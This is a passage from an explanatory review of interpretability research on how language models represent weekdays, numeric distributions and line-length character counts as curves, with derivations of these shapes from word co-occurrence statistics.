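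The activation does contain the time of day, but in different directions from the weekday. The direction of greatest variation separated the hours almost perfectly, and the next two directions formed the weekday plane. The main clock direction was at 88 degrees to that plane, and 99.8 percent of the variation among the average activations for different hours lay outside the plane.

To see which of these the model uses, they wrote prompts that lead up to a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They calculated an average predicted hour from the probabilities the model gave to 625 ways of writing a time, including "7pm" and "19:00". Then they steered the activation at "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day, at layers 2 to 28.

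If the halfway point meant midnight, the predicted hour should change a lot, but it changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move in a random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours. An equally large move along the off-ring difference between "early" and "late" made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the direction, so the method can change the predicted time when it moves the activation in the right direction. In Llama at least, the points between days on the weekday ring do not represent the time of day.

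### Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday

The other possibility is that the points between Monday and Tuesday represent uncertainty about the day. Near the output, steering halfway from Monday to Tuesday splits the probability between the two days, so the midpoint might be where the model represents a text that doesn't make clear which day it is.

Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording ranged from "always" on one day and "never" on the other, through "sometimes" on both, to "never" on the first and "always" on the second. They used every pair of days and recorded the layer 28 activation at the final full stop.

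As the sentence favoured one day less strongly, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring and stayed close to one of the two days' spokes. If uncertainty were a position on the ring, they would have moved gradually from one day's place to the other's. With "sometimes" for both days, they were 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than in the "always" and "never" sentences, but no further from the nearest spoke. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke, and they moved outwards again as it favoured that day more strongly.

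Averaging the activations would have hidden the two clusters. If half the activations for an evenly balanced sentence lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, their mean falls near Tuesday, where there may be no activations. Gupta and colleagues therefore analysed the clusters separately.

The same pattern appeared in five other sets of sentences, which expressed the uncertainty in percentages, odds or different adverbs. The evidence is weakest for neighbouring days such as Monday and Tuesday, because their spokes are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly. The evidence is clearer for days that are two or three apart.

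The spokes fit Olah's picture of a separate ray for each day, with a less certain Monday closer to the centre. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that uncertainty takes up a separate dimension. When they asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days, its answers became less certain as the numbers grew. The centroids for small and large additions formed separate rings, stacked in a shape like a curved cylinder. Steering around one ring still moved the probability through the days in order.

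### What ordinary text puts in the gaps

The points between the days might represent something other than time or uncertainty. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane and projected the rest onto it.

At first, the gaps between days seemed to be full of activations. The typical distance of an activation from its own day's centroid was 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring centroids were only 0.90 radii apart. To find the source of this scatter, the researchers replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, giving seven versions with the same preceding text. That text moved the activations for all seven days in roughly the same direction and by a similar amount, so their arrangement hardly changed.

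They then subtracted the average of the seven versions from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven separate clusters. This is a fair test for a hidden clock, because if a text moved every day forwards around the ring, subtracting the average would not undo that rotation.

The sample includes only excerpts that end in the name of one day, so it leaves out expressions such as "the night between Monday and Tuesday" that might produce activations in the gaps between days. On Mistral's ring, the point for "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, but it represents a category that includes both days rather than a moment between them. So a point in a gap can be meaningful even if the ring isn't continuous.

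### A mean between two other means

A weekday has only seven possible values, so its representation unsurprisingly looks discrete. *The Shape of Beliefs* studies a variable that is continuous by construction. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers, drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a chosen mean and standard deviation. The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its probabilities for the next number can be plotted directly as a curve. After about 100 numbers, these probabilities closely matched the distribution used to generate the list.

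The model has to infer the mean and standard deviation, which aren't in the prompt and can take any value, including a mean of 437.5. Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 while keeping the standard deviation at 100, and the activations formed a smooth, bent curve. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 around a mean of 500 gave another curve. They found similar shapes in other Llama models and in two other families of models.

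They then tried to change the mean from 300 to 500 without changing the standard deviation. The straight method adds half the difference between the centroids for 300 and 700. This moved the centre of the output to about 500 but made the distribution much too wide. Steering along a spline through the centroids also moved the mean towards 500, but kept the spread close to 100.

A half-and-half mixture of the distributions around 300 and 700 shows how this can go wrong. Its mean is exactly 500, but its standard deviation is

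$$\sqrt{100^2+200^2}\approx 224 .$$

Someone who checked only the mean would think that the steering had worked perfectly.

However, a wide distribution can also arise naturally. When a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predictions soon centred on the new mean but became much wider, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A wide distribution is a sensible response to conflicting evidence. Straight steering was meant to change only the mean, so the wide distribution it produced was wrong for that purpose.

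Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe to recognise each mean, and could estimate the probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400. They argue that this would not work for unrelated categories, such as cats, dogs and horses. But it is weak evidence of continuity, because it would also work for seven separate points spaced evenly around a circle, where the sum of Monday's and Wednesday's vectors points in exactly the same direction as Tuesday's.

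Steering along the difference between the probes for 300 and 700 again changed the shape of the distribution. Steering along a curved path built from all the probes kept the standard deviation steady, but only for means from 300 to 500. Adding a shift along each of the two curves also failed to predict the activation for a new combination of mean and standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation are therefore not two independent features that add up, at least along those curves.

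The objection to late steering applies here too, since the interventions on the centroids took place in the last layer. The spline also seems to pass through a centroid for 500, so reaching 500 doesn't test a point between centroids. The better evidence for continuity is that in-between activations occur without any intervention. A list with a mean of 350 puts the model between its states for 300 and 400, and the model's predictions are centred on 350.

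Wurgaft and colleagues studied another continuous variable, the position of a car in a valley, in a network that predicts video frames. Steering along a curve through the activations for different positions made the car move smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight path produced blurred or ambiguous cars. These frames are more convincing than their report that distances along the activation curve matched distances between outputs almost perfectly. They calculated those outputs from distances between activations, so some of that match is built in.

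### Which variables are continuous?

Among the variables in language models, the case that in-between points mean something is strongest for the mean and spread of a list of numbers, although steering them in an early layer would better test how the model uses them. There is a similar case for the car's position, which is in a separate network, but no such case for letters.

For weekdays, the evidence from Llama favours seven separate states arranged in a circle. The circle is real, and Gupta and colleagues do not dispute it. The model's confidence in a day may well be continuous, since the activations move gradually along a spoke as the wording changes.

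Months could be like weekdays, but Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, and "mid-January" is a more ordinary phrase than any for a point between Monday and Tuesday. Dates, years and colours are more promising, because writers can name values between the ones used to fit the curve. Gupta and colleagues leave colour to future work. A good test would be to fit a curve without turquoise and check whether turquoise falls on it between blue and green. The next step would be to steer an early layer to that point and see whether the model writes about turquoise.

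## How does a model count characters with a curve?

Experiments on weekdays and months show more about where a model stores a value than about how the model calculates with that value. The most detailed account of a calculation on a curve is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). It traces the number of characters in a line of text through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work.

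Many documents, such as emails, source code and court rulings, break their lines at a fixed width. To continue one of these documents, a model has to predict a line break wherever the next word won't fit. But the model receives only a series of tokens, without their lengths, and the text usually doesn't state the line width.

Suppose the width is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. A space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the line has to break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it would bring the line to 46.

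The model therefore needs the number of characters so far in the line, the line's width, the number of characters left and the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues made test texts by removing the line breaks from ordinary prose and putting them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the correct breaks with high probability.

### A curve in six dimensions

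After the first two layers, a linear probe recovers the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which is consistent with a count stored along a straight line. However, for counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, this score corresponds to a typical error of about five characters, and a single character can decide whether a word fits.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, which gave 150 centroids. These points could span 149 dimensions, but six principal components capture 95 percent of their variance. Within those six dimensions, the points follow a curve in order of the count. The curve looks like a helix in the first three components and has a more complicated twist in the next three.

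The researchers first noticed the count in a dictionary of ten million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Ten of these features track the count, each over a limited range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both are active at 50. The ranges get wider as the count rises, much as people find it harder to tell 95 objects from 100 than 5 from 10. The features also resemble place cells, which are brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings.

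Together, the ten features cover the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from these features alone, the averages stayed close to the original curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

### Why the curve ripples

A straight line that stored 150 counts would have to be very long, because neighboring counts such as 41 and 42 must be far enough apart to distinguish despite noise. The model also rescales activations before each layer, which removes most of the benefit of longer vectors. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate the counts well but take up 150 dimensions. It would also make 42 as different from 41 as from 120, so a slightly wrong estimate would be no better than a very wrong one.

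A curve is a compromise. The table shows how far apart neighbouring counts are if no vector can be longer than 1.

| Arrangement of 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Rippled loop (described below) | 5 | 0.059 |
| Perpendicular directions | 150 | 1.41 |

The rippled loop comes from a toy example by Gurnee and colleagues. They imagine 150 unit vectors around a circle, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions. They then look for the five-dimensional copy whose Gram matrix is closest to the original's in squared error.

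In the ideal Gram matrix, the similarity of two points depends only on how far apart they are around the circle. Such a pattern is a sum of waves, and the best five-dimensional copy keeps a constant and the two slowest waves, each of which takes two dimensions. If each point is similar only to its very closest neighbours, the three parts have nearly equal weight, and the cosine between two points separated by an angle $\theta$ is about

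$$\frac{1+2\cos\theta+2\cos2\theta}{5}.$$

Each count is 2.4 degrees from the next. The cosine between two counts starts at 1 and falls to 0 when they are 30 apart. It should then stay at 0, but the copy lacks the faster waves needed to keep it there. It drops to −0.25 at about 44 apart, returns to 0 at 60 and reaches 0.2 at 75, on the opposite side of the circle. Engineers call this rebound ringing, and it appears as ripples in the curve. Apart from the constant coordinate, the curve is the same bent loop on which January was closer to July than to April.

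Haiku's vectors show ringing too. Centroids for nearby counts are similar, those further apart have negative cosines, and those even further apart have positive cosines again. The probes and the ten features show the same pattern. Waves like those in the toy example account for at most 10 percent less of the variance in the count curve than the same number of principal components, which account for as much as possible. The widening ranges explain some of the difference, because regular waves treat every count alike. Through the first four layers, the similarities become more sharply peaked and the ringing gets stronger, as the toy example predicts for a more precise count.

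Gurnee and colleagues call rippled curves optimal. The toy example supports this for one chosen target, a circle of points similar only to their neighbours, and one measure of error. It does not show that this target is the best one for breaking lines. They also ran a simulation in which 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attract their six nearest neighbours on each side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, so ripples can also arise without anything calculating the best copy. With only three dimensions, the curve looks like the seam of a baseball, as do Modell and colleagues' plots of colours, dates and years. (Karkada and colleagues derive ripples from word statistics instead.)

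### Turning one curve onto another

Haiku stores the line width at the line-break tokens, on a second curve of the same kind. It has to compare the two curves to compute how close the end of the line is.

If a model represented character counts and line widths as points on a straight line, an attention head could not compute how many characters are left in a line of text. The head compares two tokens through an inner product, and the inner product of two numbers on a straight line is their product. A count of 42 with a line width of 50 gives 2,100, and so does a count of 35 with a line width of 60, but 8 characters are left in the first case and 25 in the second.

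The comparison works on a circle. If a head turns every count forward by eight places, or 19.2 degrees, 42 lands on 50 and 92 lands on 100. The inner product of the turned count and the width is therefore 1 whenever eight characters are left, whatever the width. If the count is 20 and the width is 50, the turned count is 22 places short and the inner product is 0.60. On the rippled loop, the head turns one pair of coordinates by 19.2 degrees and the other by 38.4. The inner product for the same mismatch is only 0.33, so the ripples make it easier to detect.

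A linear map can slide the loop of waves along itself, but it generally can't do this for the rippled curves from the simulation. So being able to tell the counts apart isn't enough to explain the shape of Haiku's curve.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do something very similar, and call them boundary heads. They trained separate probes for the count and the width, and compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, the highest cosine between a count and a width is only about 0.25, and it occurs when the two are equal. After the boundary head's matrices transform them, the highest cosine is close to 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no pattern.

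The exact cosine depends partly on the choice of coordinates inside the head, but the inner products that determine attention do not. These inner products make the current token attend strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full. Ringing also produces some weaker matches at the wrong distances, but the attention softmax suppresses them.

The boundary head applies one fixed matrix to every count and shifts them all by roughly the same amount. This works only because the counts and widths are arranged in matching order, so it is better evidence that a model uses a curve's order than the weekday patches, which would also have worked with seven unrelated labels.

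### Why one head is not enough

The output of a single boundary head doesn't show precisely how many characters are left. For example, one head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses several boundary heads, usually in sets of about three, and each head in a set rotates the curve by a different amount. One head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters left and again between 15 and 20, another's between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15.

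Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the lines point in different directions. The outputs sum to a curve in a plane, and the possible numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced along it. Two principal components capture 92 percent of the variance. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there were others, because a single head could not have produced the curve. They were right, which is some evidence for the account as a whole.

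### Does the next word fit?

Finally, the model compares the number of characters left with the length of the next word. About 90 percent of the way through its layers, it represents these two numbers in nearly perpendicular subspaces, each with only a moderate curve. The curves can bend less because the relevant range is short, from 1 to 15 characters.

If $r$ is the number of characters left and $w$ is the length of the next word, including its space, one can picture the two as perpendicular axes. The line should break when

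$$w-r>0 .$$

The straight line $w=r$ separates the two kinds of case, and it corresponds to a plane in the model's activation space. For "aluminum", $w$ is 9 and $r$ is 8, so the point falls on the "break" side. For "tin", $w$ is 4, so the point falls on the other side.

Gurnee and colleagues computed such a plane from average activations and tested it on real text. Its AUC was 0.91, which means that given one place where the line should break and one where it should not, the plane ranks them correctly 91 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Some of the errors come from using only three dimensions, and others from Haiku's wrong predictions of the next word.

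The AUC shows that a plane can separate the two cases, but not that the model uses that plane to decide. The features give some evidence that it does. One late feature is active only when the likely next word is too long for the line. It makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two main inputs are a feature for the coming word "aluminum" and one for the approaching end of the line. Other features suppress the break when the word just fits.

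When a word is too long for the line, Haiku does not seem to simply shift that word's probability to the line break. When the researchers removed the line breaks from a text, the model's next-word predictions changed by more than such a rule would explain. They acknowledge that the plane does not explain how the model handles words made of several tokens.

### How the first layers build the count

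Haiku has to compute the count from the lengths of the tokens, which are already encoded in the vectors it looks up for each token. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged these vectors for each token length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages formed a roughly circular pattern with ripples.

Attention heads in the first two layers turn these lengths into a count. Right after a line break, each of the relevant heads in the first layer attends only to the break. After a certain number of tokens, which differs between heads, it starts to spread its attention over the recent tokens instead. The amount of attention still on the break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line has so far.

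The average token is a little over four characters long, so the number of tokens gives a first estimate of the number of characters. One head attends to the line break for about four tokens, and while it does, its output points towards counts of 5 to 20 and away from counts of 30 to 80. As its attention moves off the break, its output becomes a mixture of this estimate and a second one of about 40. Once it no longer attends to the break, its output points towards the second estimate, adjusted for the length of the tokens it attends to. Short tokens move the estimate towards 10 to 35 characters, and long ones move it the other way.

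Such a mixture moves along a nearly straight line, so it takes several heads to produce a curve. Suppose one head's output moves to the right as the count goes from 0 to 20 and then stops, and another's moves up as the count goes from 20 to 40. Their sum moves right and then up, which makes a corner. With more heads and overlapping ranges, the corners become a smooth curve.

The five main heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads also use the first layer's estimate, which is already curved, and make it more precise. Gurnee and colleagues left the feed-forward parts out of their account because attention contributes about four times as much to the count.

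Haiku seems to measure the width of earlier lines in a similar way, with a partly different set of heads. These widths vary a little because words rarely end exactly at the limit, and the researchers do not know how Haiku combines the widths of several lines.

### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the count curve, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the part of the activation in the curve's subspace at one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, and hardly changed elsewhere. Removing a random subspace of the same size had little effect. This control is weak because a random subspace usually contains little of the activation, but that weakness would not explain why the damage was largely limited to line breaks. Removing the two-dimensional subspace for characters left had the same selective effect.

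They also replaced one count with another in the "aluminum" example. If $\mu_c$ is the centroid for count $c$, the new activation is

$$h^{*}=h+P(\mu_c-\mu_{42}),$$

where $P$ keeps only the part in the six-dimensional subspace. They made this change at three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, with the earlier token's count set six characters lower so that the two agreed. It was enough to change whether Haiku predicted a line break. Replacing the number of characters left also changed the prediction, as it should for a word that, with its space and full stop, needs ten characters.

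These changes move the activation from one centroid to another, so they do not test points between two counts. Such points could still be meaningful, because the model only estimates a line's length. Probes that pick one of the 150 counts are typically wrong by about five characters, so the activation for a line of 42 characters can easily resemble those for 39 or 46. A point between 41 and 42 may be an estimate between those counts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the nearest point on the curve gives the model's estimate and the vector's length gives its confidence, but they did not study how Haiku handles uncertainty about the count.

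### Visual illusions for a language model

The account of the heads also led to a prediction about text the model would misjudge. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@". In git diffs, which list changes to computer code, "@@" can mark where a new count should start.

Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line. Some of the heads' attention shifted to "@@", which disrupted the line-break prediction. The researchers compare the effect to visual illusions in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. The effect also appeared when they asked Haiku directly which of two lines was shorter.

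They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Before the insertion, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered this only moderately, and the break usually remained the most likely next token. A few pairs had a large effect, nearly all connected with code, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to disrupt the prediction more. This correlation supports the account of the heads, but it is less direct evidence about the curve, because a model that stored its count in another form could make the same mistake if it started counting from the wrong place.

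### Ten features or one curve?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the ten features and the curve are two descriptions of the same object. At 50 characters, for example, two features are partly active, and the activation is at a certain point on the curve. Either description gives the count, apart from small errors in rebuilding the activation.

A boundary head is more complicated to describe with features than with curves. The feature description must list how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature, which means 100 interactions per head if there are ten of each. In the curve description, the head makes one turn. The researchers call this difference a "complexity tax", and they think it may be common wherever features break up a simpler structure.

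The curve has its own drawback, because researchers have to know which variable to look for. Gurnee and colleagues started with probes and patching and made little progress. They didn't know that Haiku separates the count from the width, or that it stores the width only at line breaks, and their first probes looked for mixtures of quantities that the model keeps apart. They got these clues from the dictionary, which needed no labels. Even then, dozens of features seemed to be vaguely about line breaks until they measured how each one responded to texts of known width. They doubt that the geometric approach will be as easy for concepts that, unlike a count, have no obvious scale.

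A dictionary could also divide the curve arbitrarily. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) found, as Engels and colleagues had, that an SAE scores better in training when it divides a circle among more entries. So a larger dictionary might keep cutting a curve into smaller pieces without learning anything new. For the character count, Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of three sizes divided the curve in nearly the same way, and they call this division canonical. They suspect that the start of the line anchors the division. But they also found three features that cover the same range of counts and respond to different line widths, so the division is not completely fixed. Bhalla and colleagues found needlessly fine divisions and duplicated features on the curves of other concepts.

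### Does it hold in other models?

These findings come from one task in one model, whose weights Anthropic has not released. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) looked for the curve in open models, using 1,000 web documents with lines of up to 150 characters.

| Model | Correct line breaks | Best probe $R^2$ | Layer of best probe | Variance in three components |
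|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (range for Gemma 3 models) | 0.49 | 18 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range for GPT-2 models) | 0.36 | 6 | 79% |

Size does not explain which models can do the task. The largest GPT-2 gets 20 percent of the breaks right, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the difference comes from how much text with fixed line widths was in each model's training data. In the models that do well, the centroids usually form a smooth, ordered curve. This curve has fewer bends than Haiku's, since three components hold nearly all the variance, and it appears later in the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, it makes one turn about every 155 characters. That period may come from the test texts, because the study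 used only one line width, 150 characters.

Their evidence is correlational. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama 3.1 8B. Three components at layer 5 accounted for 96.8 percent of the centroids' variance. Removing them made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

Todd and colleagues then trained a small add-on to the model's weights to move the centroids onto a perfect helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training on the task. This suggests that the helix matters for the behaviour. But when they copied only the improved helix positions into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from other changes the training had made. They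 also point to work on a countdown task in which a model uses similar helical circuitry.

Evidence from other kinds of counting is mixed. In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found ringing and a baseball-seam curve for table row and column numbers. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied tables, nested brackets, code indentation and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. For table columns and brackets, a single component held over 90 percent of the centroids' variance. That is closer to a straight line, although they take it as a match for the character-count curve. For brackets in the smaller Gemma model, the centroids for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 stood apart. The size of numbers took four or five components and showed no clear order.

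Bassi and Tomar also looked for heads that twist these arrangements, scoring each head by how much it changes the distances between centroids. Some heads in Qwen3-4B changed the spacing of the indentation levels considerably while keeping them in order, but the Gemma models showed much less of this. A head that only rotated a curve, as in the circle example, would score zero. None of these studies of open models shows heads rotating a count curve onto a width curve, so the evidence for that step still comes only from Haiku.

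## Why do these shapes appear at all?

A model that breaks lines can use a curve of character counts to compare one count with another. But a short program can calculate word vectors by counting which words appear near each other in Wikipedia, and the months form a ring in those vectors too. That ring must come from the text. Since 2025, researchers have derived prisms, loops, rippled curves, maps and hierarchies from the same kind of counts.

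### A table of word pairs

Let $P_i$ be how often word $i$ appears, and $P_{ij}$ how often words $i$ and $j$ appear close together. If authors scattered words at random, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The co-occurrence matrix $M^\star$ records how far each pair departs from that:

$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} .$$

An entry is 0 if the pair appears together as often as chance predicts, 1 if it appears three times as often, −1 if a third as often, and −2 if never. Unless the departure from chance is large, the entry is close to the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), $\log\big(P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)\big)$.

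Word2vec reads through the text without building this table, pulling together the vectors of words that appear near each other and pushing apart the vectors of random pairs. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that with enough dimensions, the inner products of the vectors would equal the PMI. In practice the vectors have a few hundred dimensions for many thousands of words, so they can only approximate the table, and nobody knew which approximation word2vec learns.

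Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the answer for a simplified version. They replaced word2vec's loss with the first terms of its Taylor series and chose convenient weights for frequent and rare pairs. Apart from constants, the loss then becomes

$$\|WW^\top-M^\star\|^2 ,$$

where row $i$ of $W$ is the vector for word $i$. Training therefore makes the Gram matrix of the word vectors as close to $M^\star$ as the number of dimensions allows.

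The solution uses the eigenvectors of $M^\star$. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. If $\phi_\mu$ is the eigenvector with the $\mu$-th largest eigenvalue $\lambda_\mu$, scaled to length 1, then coordinate $\mu$ of word $i$ is

$$w_{i\mu}=\sqrt{\lambda_\mu}\;\phi_\mu(i).$$

An embedding with $d$ dimensions keeps the $d$ largest eigenvalues. If the vectors start out very small, the model learns these dimensions one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue.

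The simplification lowers accuracy only slightly. On a standard set of analogies, word2vec vectors trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia scored 68.0 percent, and vectors calculated directly from $M^\star$ scored 66.3 percent. Vectors calculated from the PMI table scored only 8.4 percent. Word pairs that almost never appear together have huge negative entries in that table, and these entries dominate the fit, whereas no entry of $M^\star$ is below −2.

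The first complication is that word2vec normally learns two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for when it appears in another word's context. The loss then determines the shape only up to an invertible linear map, the same freedom that makes angles between unembeddings arbitrary. The 2026 paper on symmetry by Karkada and colleagues removes this freedom by assuming a particular starting point for training. The second complication is that about half the eigenvalues of the real $M^\star$ are negative, which is impossible for a Gram matrix. The 2026 version of the formula uses their absolute values. Its predictions, which rely on the simpler case without negative eigenvalues, are more accurate for the relative sizes of the components than for their absolute size.

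### Independent attributes give prisms

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a list of two-valued attributes, such as male or female, or royal or not royal. In the simplest version, both values of an attribute are equally common. Having the same value of attribute $k$ multiplies how often two words appear together by $1+s_k$, and having different values multiplies it by $1-s_k$. The attributes act independently, so their factors multiply.

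Suppose $s$ is 0.2 for gender and 0.5 for royalty. "King" and "queen" share royalty but not gender, so they appear together $1.5\times0.8=1.2$ times as often as they would by chance. For "king" and "man" the ratio is $0.5\times1.2=0.6$, and for "king" and "woman" it is $0.5\times0.8=0.4$.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on whether word $i$ has attribute $k$, then

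$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}=c+\sum_k\gamma_k\,\alpha_i^{(k)}\alpha_j^{(k)},\qquad \gamma_k=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}.$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every pair, and centring removes it. What remains is the Gram matrix of vectors that give each attribute its own axis:

| Word | Gender axis | Royalty axis |
|---|---|---|
| King | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Queen | −0.45 | 0.74 |
| Man | 0.45 | −0.74 |
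| Woman | −0.45 | −0.74 |

These are the corners of a rectangle, so king minus man plus woman is exactly queen. With more attributes, the words are the corners of a box in more dimensions. All its gender edges are parallel and equally long, so the box is a prism for gender and for every other attribute.

Taking the logarithm matters because the raw ratios also produce components for combinations of attributes, such as "female and royal", which distort the parallelograms. On Wikipedia text, Korchinski and colleagues got more analogies right with the logarithm than with the raw ratio, and the accuracy levelled off as they added dimensions. Because $M^\star$ only approximates the logarithm, it gives approximate parallelograms.

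The theory does not need a word for every combination of attributes. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15 percent of the 4,096 possible words, which removes over 97 percent of the co-occurrence table, and added noise to the rest. The analogies still worked well. It matters more that each attribute affects a word's surroundings independently of the others. Making a noun plural changes its surroundings in much the same way whatever the noun is, which may be why Fournier and colleagues found regular offsets mainly for grammatical relations.

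Offsets between real word pairs are far from identical, even when the pairs share a relation. Karkada and colleagues (2025) compared the offsets of about 30 word pairs, such as "went" and "going", for each relation. Each offset behaved like a shared vector plus a random vector specific to that pair. As the researchers added dimensions, the shared vector at first stood out more clearly from this random noise, then less clearly. Analogy scores sometimes stayed high even as the noise grew, because the words also moved further apart, which left the right answer with fewer close competitors. This is another reason a good analogy score doesn't prove that the words form a neat prism.

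### Distance alone gives waves

Months differ by degree, so yes-or-no attributes don't describe them well. Karkada et al. (2026) assume that how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. They call this translation symmetry because shifting every month by the same amount leaves these rates unchanged. The assumption is close to true in Wikipedia.

The four seasons are enough to show how this produces a ring. Suppose their part of $M^\star$ is

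$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2&-0.2&0.2\\0.2&1&0.2&-0.2\\-0.2&0.2&1&0.2\\0.2&-0.2&0.2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn. Neighbouring seasons then appear together 22 percent more often than chance predicts, and opposite seasons 18 percent less often. Multiplying the matrix by $(1,0,-1,0)$ gives $(1.2,0,-1.2,0)$, so this contrast between winter and summer is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.2. The full set is:

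| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Winter against summer | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Spring against autumn | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

Centring removes the constant pattern and leaves eigenvalues of 1.2, 1.2 and 0.4. After scaling, the first two components put winter at $(0.77,0)$, spring at $(0,0.77)$, summer at $(-0.77,0)$ and autumn at $(0,-0.77)$. The seasons are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order, and these two components account for 86 percent of the variance. The third component raises winter and summer by 0.32 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. Months also form a saddle-shaped ring in three dimensions, which Karkada and colleagues call "Calendar Pringles".

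The diagonal entries, which measure how often a word appears near itself, make little difference. Raising them all from 1 to 1.5 would add 0.5 to every eigenvalue without changing the patterns or their order.

Apart from the constant, the patterns in the table are waves. Two complete one cycle a year, a season apart, and the third completes two. The same holds for any number of evenly spaced points on a loop. If $t$ is the angle around the year, the vectors are

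$$w(t)=(a_1\cos t,\ a_1\sin t,\ a_2\cos2t,\ a_2\sin2t,\ \dots).$$

The amplitudes depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls as the gap between two words grows. For months and years the fall is roughly exponential. If the whole loop has length 2 and co-occurrence falls by a factor of $e$ over a distance $\sigma$, then for many points

$$a_n\propto\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}} .$$

Slow waves therefore make up the first components. With $\sigma=1$, the once-a-year wave has nearly four times the variance of the twice-a-year wave, so a plot of the first two components shows a circle, and the ripples appear only in later ones. Gurnee and colleagues' capacity argument for ripples uses the same mathematics, because it also starts from similarities that depend only on distance.

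### Open curves and maps

A range of years has a beginning and an end, so its waves do not have to complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest component broadly contrasts early years with late ones, and the next contrasts the middle of the period with both ends. Plotting one against the other gives an open arch, which would explain why the 20th-century years in GPT-2 appear to form a ring.

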